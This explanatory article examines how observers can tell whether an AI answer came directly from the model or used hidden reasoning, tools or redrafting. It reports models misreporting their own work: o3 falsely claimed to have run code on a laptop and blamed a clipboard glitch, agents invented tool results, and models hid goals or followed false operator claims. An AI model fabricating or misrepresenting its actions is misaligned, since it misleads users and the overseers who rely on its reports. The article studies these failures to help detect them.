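# Telling direct answers from tool-assisted or iterative ones by observable traces

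## What an outside observer sees, and what counts as a direct answer

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models through chat services and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests. Before replying to a question, the model may reason at length in text that the provider withholds, another program may run a search or a calculation for it, or the model may write several versions and keep the last. It may also answer without any of these steps. Researchers measuring what a model can do unaided need to know which of these happened, as do readers deciding how far to trust a figure. Methods for finding out from the outside rely on the trace of an answer, which is everything an observer can record about its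 production, from the wording to the timing.

### One multiplication, four ways

Suppose a user asks for 4,738,291 × 6,152,847 and the service replies with only the correct product, 29,153,979,564,477. At least four different processes could have produced that reply.

In the simplest case, the model writes the product straight out. Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) note in *Close enough?* that Llama 3 treats any number of up to three digits as one token, whereas the Qwen models split numbers into single digits. The fourteen-digit product therefore takes fourteen tokens in Qwen and as few as five in Llama 3. For each token the model makes one forward pass, in which the text so far goes once through all the model's layers to produce a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks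 one. "Answering in one pass" is therefore a loose way of saying that the model goes through the answer once, from the first digit to the last, with nothing written beforehand, even though it makes a forward pass for each token.

That would be impressive for numbers of this size. Bolton and colleagues gave small models the bare prompt "x × y =" and let them generate at most ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of the products right when neither number had more than two digits, and 26.5% when both had three. Large models do far better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports results for thirteen of them multiplying four-digit numbers with no written reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 31.5% for GLM-4.7 to 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B. Neither set of figures covers seven-digit numbers, for which a correct answer produced this way would be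 surprising. The example includes this case because the same four histories are possible for easier multiplications, which models could plausibly get right this way.

The model may instead work first and answer afterwards. It writes that 4,738,291 × 6,000,000 is 28,429,746,000,000 and that 4,738,291 × 152,847 is 724,233,564,477, then adds the two. The provider shows the user only the sum. Text that the model generates before its answer and the provider withholds is called hidden reasoning. It consists of ordinary tokens, and it helps because every later forward pass can use the partial products already written. OpenAI brought it to its API with the o1 models in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison singled out these tokens, which customers paid for but could not see, as the most interesting new feature. The number of tokens varies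 widely. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models used between 5,000 and 30,000 on a single calculation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used 116 to 153 to multiply numbers of one or two digits.

To use a calculator, the model generates a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that specifies the calculator and the two numbers. The model cannot execute the call itself. Other software, called the harness, does so and returns the result to the model, which then writes the reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of state. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide to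 the Claude models, illustrates a typical run with a question about the weather in Paris. Claude reasons and requests a weather lookup, the harness returns "20°C, sunny", and Claude writes a sentence about the weather. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, so a calculator is a plausible source of the seven-digit product.

The remaining history is iterative reconstruction, which means building an answer over several rounds of drafting, checking and revising, or from several attempts, with or without tools. For example, the model may draft a product, check that it ends in 7 (because 1 × 7 = 7) and is near 29 trillion, find a mistake and rewrite it, or the harness may run the model five times and return the most common product.

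Hidden reasoning, tool calls and redrafting often occur in the same reply. A direct answer is generated from the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed) without any of the three. In the example, the user receives the same fourteen digits however the model produced them, so any suspicion about their origin has to come from other knowledge, such as how badly models multiply.

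### Reasoning summaries

The text that many services label as the model's thinking is separate from the hidden reasoning, though a user could easily confuse the two. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summary, that the answering model never receives it, and that no setting returns the original reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, has an example in which a user asks for the capital of France. The model answers in one short sentence, but the summary beside it is a paragraph long and describes considering whether to add "just a hint of that charm" before deciding to keep things brief. A reader cannot check whether the hidden tokens contained any such deliberation.

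A missing reasoning summary proves little, because a model can reason without the response including one. Anthropic's newer models omit the summary text by default, and OpenAI's customers have to request it. According to a reply describing OpenAI's internal position in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, the omission is known and expected for o3 under some conditions, particularly when the request includes tools. Vercel's gateway, which relays requests to models, has a setting that removes the reasoning text from the response without turning off reasoning.

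Text that appears in place of a reasoning summary may not be one. Several Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls, and in the setting that returns summaries, these notes arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, with nothing to tell the two apart. The presence of a block is more useful than its text. The API sends no thinking block when a Claude model skips its thinking on an easy request, and an empty one when the model has reasoned but the text is withheld. For a reply without tool calls, an API customer can therefore tell hidden reasoning from none, provided that Anthropic's servers behave as documented. Google's *Gemini 생각*, a Korean-language guide, describes a similar arrangement in which every thought step carries an encrypted signature, even after minimal reasoning, though its summary may be empty.

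### Who can observe what

Seven channels make up the trace of an answer, and no outsider has all of them.

| Channel | What it contains | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The reply, with any steps it shows | Chat user, API customer, harness operator, provider |
| Self-report | The model's own account of how it reached the answer | The same four |
| Execution log | The harness's record of which tool calls ran, with inputs and outputs | Harness operator; the provider, for tools on its own servers |
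| Delay | Time to the first visible piece of the answer (first-token delay), and the pace afterwards | Chat user, roughly; API customer, harness operator and provider, precisely; network administrator, from packet times |
| Token count | Visible tokens, and the number of unseen reasoning tokens that the provider reports (hidden token count) | API customer, harness operator, provider |
| Network traffic | Sizes, times and destinations of encrypted packets | Network administrator, and whoever runs either end of the connection |
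| Repeated or altered questions | How answers change when someone asks again or changes the wording | Anyone who can send questions |

The chat user has the least evidence. They can read the reply, time it, ask again, and ask the model how it reached its answer, though the model's explanation is only more generated text.

An API customer also gets a structured record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints an abridged one from OpenAI's o4-mini for a word problem about a ship. It contains the text of the answer, an empty field for tool calls, and a count of 2,950 generated tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden reasoning. If the provider's count is honest, the customer can conclude from it that the answer was not direct. The empty field shows only that the model passed no call to the customer's own software. Whether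 it also rules out a tool on the provider's servers depends on what the provider chooses to report.

Customers can also try to force a direct answer, for comparison with other answers, by switching reasoning off, but this works only on some models. Anthropic's API rejects the request on Claude Opus 5.5 and a number of other models, and Google warns that the "minimal" setting on its Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off. In their research, Baherwani and colleagues disabled reasoning through a request parameter but acknowledge that they could not control how each provider served its model. Their figures for unaided multiplication therefore depend partly on the providers having actually turned reasoning off.

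The provider can record everything, and other observers depend on what it releases. The harness operator may be the provider or a company that has built its own agent on a rented model. Such a company has a log of every call that passed through its harness, but not the hidden reasoning. A network administrator cannot read encrypted text and sees only traffic that crosses the administrator's own network. That traffic includes packets from a web search by an agent on an office laptop, but not a calculation that the provider runs in its own data centre.

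Almost anyone can ask a model the same question again, and an experiment with economics problems gives some idea of how useful that is. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested thirty-eight models on four versions of each of sixty graduate-level problems, asking each version five times. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, whereas reasoning models varied their answers. This is a difference in tendency between groups, so five repeats of a single question would be weak evidence about any one model. Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems cut accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, but the loss did not differ detectably between reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it did not help tell them apart.

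### Hard cases for the definition

Whether an answer is direct has to be judged over the whole turn, from the user's message to the finished reply. After a calculator has run, the harness calls the model again with a prompt that now contains the result, such as 29,153,979,564,477, and the model copies out the digits without writing anything first. If only that last call counted, every tool-assisted answer would be direct. Anthropic likewise treats a run of tool calls and results as a single assistant turn.

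Work done before the turn is harder to classify. Suppose a calculator computes a product on Monday, the harness stores it, and another user asks the same question on Tuesday. If the harness returns the stored reply without calling the model, the model generates nothing, so the reply is not a direct answer. If the harness puts the stored product into Tuesday's prompt, the model copies it with no tool call, hidden reasoning or draft, which meets the definition. It seems best to accept this as a direct answer and note that the prompt contained the result of an earlier tool call. If earlier tool use ruled out a direct answer, nobody could call an answer direct without knowing the history of every sentence in the prompt.

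Reasoning can be stored in much the same way. *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) describes a system that condenses long reasoning into short "skill cards" and inserts the relevant cards into later prompts to guide the model along a more direct path. The cards hold procedures rather than finished answers, and the model may still reason, but less. An observer who counted only the tokens in the later request would miss the longer reasoning that produced the cards.

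Memory raises the same problem. Google describes the Gemini API as stateless, meaning that the model treats every request independently and has no access to its thinking in earlier turns unless the customer's software sends that context back. A service that "remembers" last week's session has saved something from it and inserted it into the context. Hidden reasoning can also be carried forward this way, though the documented defaults differ. Most current Claude models keep the hidden reasoning of earlier turns in context, while OpenAI illustrates a conversation in which reasoning tokens are dropped after each step. If a user who has received the seven-digit product then asks for 4,738,291 × 152,847, a model that still has its earlier hidden text can copy the partial product from it instead of multiplying again.

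Answers are hardest to classify when the harness inserts documents that the model didn't request. A harness can search a company's files or the web as soon as a question arrives and paste the passages it finds into the prompt, without the user seeing any of this. The answer is strictly a direct one because the model made no tool call, but the user would probably call it assisted. Both descriptions are partly right because the model answered directly from a prompt that included passages the user hadn't written.

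A reply that sets out the two partial products and adds them still counts as direct if the model used no tool and no hidden reasoning. It is very different from a reply of only fourteen digits, though, because the model can draw on the written steps as it produces the answer. Akimitsu found that models explained themselves without being asked in 58.3% of replies. Asking for a complete explanation raised that share to 92.8% and accuracy from 0.49 to 0.56. A test of what a model can do without steps must therefore prevent visible steps too, as Bolton and colleagues did with a ten-token limit. A reply that gives one product, announces a mistake and gives another is not direct, because it includes an earlier draft. Visible steps also don't rule out hidden ones, because a model can reason out of sight first and write up the calculation afterwards.

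### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Did it use a calculator?" can mean three things. The first is whether a tool ran. That is a question about the harness, and we can answer it from a complete and accurate execution log.

The question can also be whether the answer depended on the tool. If the model had already found the product in its hidden reasoning, the log may contain a calculator call that made no difference to the answer. To test for dependence, an operator can change what the tool returns. If the harness returns a product ending in 487 instead of 477 and the reply repeats the false number, the reply depended on the tool. If the reply still ends in 477, the model either ignored the result or checked it. Only someone who controls the harness can run this test, and its result applies to the altered run, so the operator still has to infer whether the original answer depended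 on the tool.

An observer may instead want to know what computation produced the answer, which neither a log nor an altered result can show. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication* describes a model whose training gradually removed the written steps. The model's early layers compute products of pairs of digits and store them at particular positions, and later layers retrieve the ones needed for each digit of the output. A standard model never developed that structure. To a user, the trained model answers directly with no steps, although its internal computation closely resembles long multiplication.

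Wrong answers sometimes help an outside observer infer how a model computed them. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the wrong digit matched the correct one in being odd or even in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% by chance. The Llama and Gemma models they tested showed no such pattern. They suggest that Qwen tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than which digit it is, but they leave checking this inside the model to future work. A working calculator would not make such mistakes, so an observer could learn more about how answers were produced from a batch of wrong products than from the correct product in the example.

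## What o3's false claims of running code show about self-reports

Asking a model whether it ran code is the easiest check, but an unreliable one. The non-profit research lab Transluce showed this in a study published in April 2025. It tested a pre-release version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, without giving it a code tool, so any claim by the model to have run a program was false. A run in which the observer knows or has arranged how the model produces its answers is called a reference condition, and ordinary users rarely have one.

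Human prompters and automated investigators (language models set up to question another model) held more than 1,000 conversations with o3. Transluce then searched the transcripts with Docent, its software that uses language models to find and group behaviours across many conversations. In 71 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. In one of them, o3 said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro and copied the numbers into its answer. These are cases of fabricated tool use, in which a model reports a tool's result although the harness executed no tool call.

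The 71 transcripts show that o3 repeatedly made false claims of running code and could maintain them when questioned. They don't measure how often it did this in normal use, because the prompters and investigators were looking for strange behaviour and followed it up when they found it.

### A prime number lost to the clipboard

In one of the published conversations, a user asked o3 for a random prime number, and it gave a long number. When the user questioned whether it was really prime, o3 replied that it had overwhelming statistical evidence, a phrase a programmer might use for the result of repeated probabilistic tests. The user pressed further, and o3 claimed to have checked the number with SymPy, a Python mathematics library, and displayed the program's supposed output, complete with running times.

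The number was divisible by 3, which anyone can check by adding up its digits, and a working primality test would have rejected it at once. When the user pointed out the factor, o3 still claimed to have run code and blamed a typing error made while entering the number into the chat. It said that it had generated a genuine prime but lost it to a clipboard glitch, and that the original was gone because it had since closed the interpreter.

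Each new account fitted what the user had found out so far and left the user less to check. The user could have tested the number in seconds and rerun the SymPy check, but could not test a prime that o3 said was lost. A user who had stopped after the second reply would have had a program, an output and timings, and so more reason than before to believe that a tool had run.

### Rewards, missing reasoning and imitation

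Transluce and its readers proposed several explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One explanation is that the rewards used in training may have encouraged these false claims. OpenAI states in the o3 system card that it trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, a confident guess never scores lower than an admission of ignorance and sometimes scores higher. If another model grades the answers against a checklist, a sentence such as "I verified this in Python" may earn credit even though the grader can't check it. A commenter on Transluce's report argued that o3's behaviour was exactly what one would expect from a model that had learned to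 exploit such graders.

Transluce found that the o-series models, including the earlier o1 and o3-mini, more often falsely claimed to use a code tool than OpenAI's GPT models did. This fits the explanation, but the two families differ in more than their rewards. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini requests beyond its abilities and found that it sometimes claimed to have completed them, and that its reasoning frequently showed an intention to deceive. They suspect that the cause is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its safety policies, but they also suggest other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

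o3's false claims about using tools may also be part of a broader tendency to make more claims. Willison quotes OpenAI's finding that o3 made more claims overall than o1, both right and wrong. On PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test, o3 was accurate on 59% of questions and hallucinated on 33%, while o1 was accurate on 47% and hallucinated on 16%. OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. PersonQA did not measure claims about tools, so it cannot show that o3's claims of running code on a laptop have the same cause.

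Models can make this kind of false claim without reasoning training. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) includes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has no hidden-reasoning mode. Asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers traced its internal activity and found no sign that it had done the calculation. It seemed to be guessing, although they could not rule out computation that their method missed.

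A second explanation is that o3 no longer had access to the reasoning behind its earlier answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the system drops hidden reasoning between steps of a conversation, so when the user asks "How did you get that?", the model's context contains the prime number but not the reasoning that led to it. If that reasoning contained a guess, the model can't check, and it has to explain its answer from the visible conversation alone. This would explain why the story became more elaborate with every question.

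The missing reasoning does not explain why o3 invented a laptop. Even without its earlier reasoning, o3 could have replied that it had no way of running code, or that it did not know how it had arrived at the number. Missing reasoning also cannot account for false claims a model makes in its first reply. A fairly clean test would be to run the same conversations with and without the earlier reasoning in the prompt and count the false claims in each.

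The remaining explanation is that o3 was imitating people. A commenter on the report described asking o3 to read some documents and being told that this had taken "a weekend" or "an afternoon", when it had taken 36 seconds. The commenter thought "lying" was a strange word for this, because the claim was obviously false, it gave the model no advantage, and a person given the same task could have said it in good faith. On this view, o3 was playing a character, as an improvising actor does, and filled in the details from human writing, in which people check numbers on laptops and sometimes lose things from the clipboard.

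The commenter conceded that the argument about gain is weaker for the laptop, because a user who believes that code ran may trust the answer more. But both explanations could apply. Imitation explains the content of the stories well, while rewards could explain why o3 told a story when it might have admitted that it had no tool. Another commenter made the imitation account more specific. A chat model continues a transcript in which one character is an assistant, and unless it learns in training that this assistant doesn't have weekends, the character could plausibly mention a weekend of reading.

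None of the three has decisive evidence behind it, but under any of them, a language model can generate running times, library names and the model of the laptop as easily as the claim that it ran code. Someone judging an answer from outside therefore has no more reason to trust a detailed account than a vague one until somebody checks the details.

### Carrying the one

A model can give a false self-report even when it isn't missing a tool and the user isn't suspicious. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, "What is 36+59?", and told it to answer in one word. It answered 95. When asked to explain briefly how it got that answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

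The researchers compared this account with the model's internal activity. They represented that activity as features, which are patterns that respond to recognisable properties of the text, such as a number ending in 9, and traced which features influenced which. They found two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum near 92. The other added the last digits exactly, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. The same features appeared whether the researchers gave the model the bare sum or the conversational question, so the change of wording did not cause the difference between the model's account and its method.

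The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in other contexts, including a journal citation where the model had to supply a year and would normally write 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature determined the last digit.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but it has to learn to add in its head without such guidance, so it develops its own method. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so it can't rule out that the model also does some carrying. But the researchers did find a mechanism that accounts for the answer and clearly differs from the one the model described.

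This failure is milder than o3's, since the sum was right and nobody would be harmed by believing that Claude carried the one. But Claude answered directly and described a sequence of intermediate steps. Both models reported a more orderly procedure than the one they followed. Further questions would not have exposed Claude's error, because a model that really carried the one could give the same replies.

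Explanations that sound self-critical can be just as poor a guide. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, the models were then told the correct ages and asked to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. But it was also the least accurate of the six when it saw the answers without any framing, at 23% (guessing would give 33%), and the most confident, at 88% on average. The study supports few conclusions about models in general because it used only three texts and measured explanations by counting keywords. Still, it illustrates how easily a model can write a good diagnosis once told it was wrong.

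### Training a model to describe its own computations

If models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, training them on correct explanations might help. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Transluce, tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They ran experiments on a target model, then trained a second model, the explainer, to predict the results. In the cases relevant here, the explainer began as a copy of the target. The target stayed fixed while the explainer was trained, so this is self-explanation in a loose sense.

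In the experiment closest to an outside observer's problem, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a line such as "Hint: A", with the hinted letter chosen at random. They ran each question again without the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. The researchers arranged the questions so that the hint affected the answer in about half of them.

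Before training, Qwen3-8B got both parts right in 8.9% of cases. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so in effect it almost always denied that the hint had influenced it. After training, it got both parts right in 83.4% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B reached 58.1% after the same training about Qwen.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the target model a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal activity with activity from the same sentence about Rome, and checked whether the output changed from France to Italy. The explainer's task was to predict the outcome. Training raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 5.0% to 64.0% for Qwen3-8B, while Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.1%.

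In the third, the explainer described what kinds of input activate an internal feature of Llama-3.1-8B, for example "city names". Another language model scored how similar these descriptions were to reference descriptions. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100. An untrained model scored 40.1 on the best of five attempts, and reusing the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. The trained copy reached 71% of its final score with only 0.8% of the training features.

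Li and colleagues interpret the copies' advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. The feature-description results complicate this interpretation a little. Llama-3-8B and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1 at describing the target's features, about the same as the target's own copy, whereas the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9. The larger model's score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its internal representations and the target's. Much of the advantage evidently comes from similarity to the target, which a closely related model can also have.

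So training can make self-reports more accurate. A few tens of thousands of examples produced large improvements, at least on the kinds of question the training covered. But Li and colleagues never asked a model whether it had called a tool, reasoned out of sight or revised a draft. Users also can't apply the method to a commercial model whose training the provider controls. Even the trained explainers were wrong in about one in six of the hint cases and more than a third of the altered-internals cases, and Li and colleagues insist that in high-stakes settings people must always validate such explanations with more rigorous methods. They also warn that a model that better understands how it works may be better able to deceive.

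For hints, a user could do the validation without an explainer, by asking the question again with the hint removed.

### Claims of unperformed actions in 2026 system cards

Developers publish system cards describing how they tested a model and what they found. The cards from 2026 contain some evidence on false process claims, but little of it shows how often models make them.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describes a test using prompts that called for a capability the model lacked. Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models frequently invented tool calls and results, as if a shell or a database had responded. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It also avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of prompts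 with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder.

That is a large improvement, and it suggests that o3's behaviour was avoidable. The prompts were designed to elicit invented actions, so the remaining 15.2% does not measure how often they appear in everyday answers. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, which shows that newer models do not automatically do better.

Later cards show that the problem persists in longer tasks. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi reports that, among other failures, the model claimed to be monitoring pull requests (proposed code changes) when it was not, and fabricated a verification of which model had produced a transcript. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often such failures occur. They are harder to notice than the laptop stories because this kind of agent does use real tools, so its false claims appear among many true ones.

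Two other findings concern honesty more generally. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often went along with system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. An operator could therefore ask the model to pass off a looked-up answer as its own knowledge, or the reverse, and users normally can't see such instructions.

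### What a self-report is worth

A claim such as "I ran this in Python" is evidence that code ran only if the model makes it more often when code has run than when it hasn't. The ratio of these two frequencies is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable an observation is under one process than another. If the ratio is 1, the claim provides no evidence about whether code ran.

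The Mythos Preview figures allow a rough calculation if we assume that every hallucination in the capability test was a claim to have used a missing tool, and that the models always reported real tool use. For Opus 4.6, which hallucinated on 74.0% of the prompts, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.740, or about 1.4. Someone who thought it equally likely that a tool had or hadn't run should then raise the probability that it had from 50% to only 57% after a report of tool use. For Mythos Preview, the ratio would be about 6.6, and the probability would rise to 87%. Both assumptions are crude, and the prompts were harder than ordinary ones, so the true ratios in everyday use are probably higher. But users can't calculate the ratio without knowing how often the model makes such false claims on the kind of question they're asking.

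A self-report is therefore weak evidence about whether a tool ran unless it is checked, and how weak depends on the model. It is even weaker evidence about the computation behind a direct answer, as the 36 + 59 case suggests. Denials call for the same caution, because models can fail to disclose what shaped their output. The untrained Qwen model almost never acknowledged that a hint had influenced its answer, though the hint often decided it, and Anthropic found that a version of Claude trained to pursue a hidden goal tended not to reveal it when asked.

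A self-report is more useful when it names something an observer can test. The user in the prime-number conversation needed only to divide the number by 3 to see that it wasn't prime. A clock showing that 36 seconds have passed disproves a claim to have spent a weekend reading. If the harness operator releases the execution log, an observer can check it for a program the agent claims to have run. Researchers who did this on a large scale could measure how often agents fabricate tool use.

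A failed check can refute a specific claim outright, but a passed check usually establishes less than it seems to. If a user reruns the code that a model displays and gets the same output, the output is correct, but the model may have predicted it without running anything, which is easy for a short program. A match is stronger evidence when the output is hard to predict. If the model reports the correct hash of a long file (a string calculated from the file's entire contents), it almost certainly didn't guess, although it might in principle have calculated the hash in hidden reasoning rather than with a tool. In each case the evidence comes from the check, and the self-report is useful mainly for identifying what to check.

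## Checking 33,583 agent answers against their execution logs

A researcher with execution logs can check every answer in the same way, while a user who has only the answer can check only the claims that happen to be checkable. Gurram (2026) took this approach in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a study of 33,583 runs of thirteen agents that answered questions by calling simulated tools for calendars, weather, medical records and shopping. Full logs survive for 20,910 of the runs. For the rest, all from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), Gurram had only the final answer and the number of steps.

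The right answers can be known because the tools are simulated. The weather tool generates random temperatures, but the request sets the generator's starting point, so the same request always returns the same temperature. Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls to such tools, and the simulator reproduced every result. A model can't have learned these temperatures in training, so without calling the tool it can give the right one only by luck.

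### The four checks

Gurram's validator is a program that compares each run with what the question required. It doesn't use a language model. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a patient an appointment with a particular doctor on 12 May.

The validator first checks that the agent executed every required tool call, in the right order where order matters. It then checks that the parameters that reached the tool, such as the patient, doctor and date, match the question. Next, it checks state by comparing the changes the agent made with the changes the user asked for, so a second, unwanted appointment counts as an error. Finally, it extracts values such as dates, prices and temperatures from the answer. Every required value must be there, and every value in the answer must come from the correct tool result, the question, or simple arithmetic such as an average. An answer is correct only if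 it passes all four checks, or three if the task changes nothing.

The benchmark stored a list of required calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 checkable tasks the list contradicted the question the agent received. Gurram therefore rebuilt the requirements from the questions.

A separate rule flags a run for fabricated tool use if the agent obtained no tool output but its answer still asserts an action or result that should have come from a tool. Refusals, empty answers, unfilled placeholders and statements of intent ("I will check the weather") don't count. The validator has its own code for fabrication, which also covers an agent that claims to have made a booking that failed.

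### Why the text alone misses it

Many evaluations score an agent by comparing its answer with a reference text. In this benchmark, the references describe the task (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai") and do not contain the answer. The word-matching score that Gurram tested accepts an answer if it shares the reference's opening or one of the reference's first longer words, so an invented forecast can pass because it contains the word "weather".

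On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% by word matching and 5.6% by the validator. It executed no tool in 94% of the runs, and the validator classified 51.0% as fabricated. The low validator score reflects more than a penalty for skipping a step, since only 7.5% of the answers passed the check on their values. The two scoring methods also rank models differently. OpenAI's o3-mini came first of seven models under the validator, with 77.1%, and second to last under word matching.

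People reading the answers also missed fabrications. Three annotators labelled 100 runs as correct or incorrect, using the same descriptive references, and were unanimous on 91. The validator could score 85 of these runs and disagreed with the majority of annotators on 18. Gurram compared the 18 disputed answers with recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. Their close agreement did not prevent these errors because they all lacked the same information. Anyone who sees only the text of an answer has much the same limitation.

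### How often the agents fabricated tool use

The rates below come from runs in which the harness was set to corrupt the agent's first tool call, for an experiment described later. The corruption can't have caused the fabrications, because those runs had no tool call to corrupt.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Fabricated, by the rule | Runs without a call that a judge model counted as fabricated |
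|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 126 | 42.5% | 97 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 190 | 38.5% | 131 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 81 | 18.0% | 46 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 12 | 18.0% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 78 | 17.0% | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 120 | 14.5% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 30 | 11.0% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 28 | 10.5% | 24 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 6 | 8.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 60 | 6.5% | 16 |
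| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 1 | 0.0% | 0 |

The rule gives rates from 0 to 42.5%, which Gurram treats as lower bounds. He tested the rule against a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, on all 734 runs without a tool call. The judge agreed with 96.4% of the runs the rule flagged (its precision). The rule caught 66.3% of the cases the judge found (its recall), or 73.0% if pure placeholders don't count as fabrications. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, using the judge's count raises the rate from 38.5% to 65.5%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, and Gurram calls them provisional until people have labelled the runs. A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed closely with the first, but both are OpenAI models and could easily share the same mistakes.

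The judge's counts also give a better estimate of the likelihood ratio for a reported tool result than the system-card figures in the previous section. GPT-4.1-mini's answers included a tool result in 28 of its 30 runs without a tool call. Even if they included one in every run with a call, the ratio would be only 30 ÷ 28, or about 1.07. A reader who believed that a tool had run would usually be right, but only because this model called a tool in 85% of its runs; the reported result would be almost no evidence. GPT-4o-mini's answers included a tool result in 29 of its 120 runs without a call, so its ratio could be as high as 4.1. These ratios apply to Gurram's harness, which is responsible for much of the problem.

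### An answer written before the tool runs

All thirteen agents ran in ReAct, a text-based loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and actions. In early versions of this loop, the model wrote a tool's name and arguments as ordinary text, and the harness had to extract them from that text (*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, 2026).

When a user asks for the weather in Mumbai, the model writes a line beginning "Action:" that names the weather tool and the city. It should then stop and wait for the result. A harness can enforce this with a stop sequence, a string of text at which generation ends. Gurram's harness had none, so the model could carry on and write a line beginning "Final Answer:" that gave a temperature. The harness then read the whole text and checked for a final answer first. When it found one, it ended the run without executing the action.

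The proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote an action and a final answer together, so it had requested a tool, unlike o3, which claimed to have run code on a laptop it didn't have. But the model also supplied a result before any tool could return one, and the harness delivered that result. Gurram therefore describes the fabrications as a joint product of model and harness.

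Other harnesses handle the same situation differently. *ToolMATH* (2026) requires the model to wait for the tool's output after writing an action. In the tool-calling mode of *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), a run ends only when the model gives a final answer without requesting another tool, so a reply containing both would not end the run.

The interface can greatly affect how often the same model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where the model issues each call as a structured object that the harness can parse directly. The comparison probably changes more than one thing, since native function calling normally includes a list of the arguments each tool accepts, which Gurram's prompt omitted. Still, a rate of fabricated tool use measured in one harness can't be assumed to hold in another.

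A harness can also prevent a model from writing a tool call. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Infineon, tested models that extract figures from the datasheets of electronic components. To get well-formed answers, they supplied a template that the output had to follow. The template applied only to the final reply on Anthropic's models, but on the server running a Qwen model it applied from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. Qwen then filled in the template without opening any datasheets and invented the source text it was supposed to quote.

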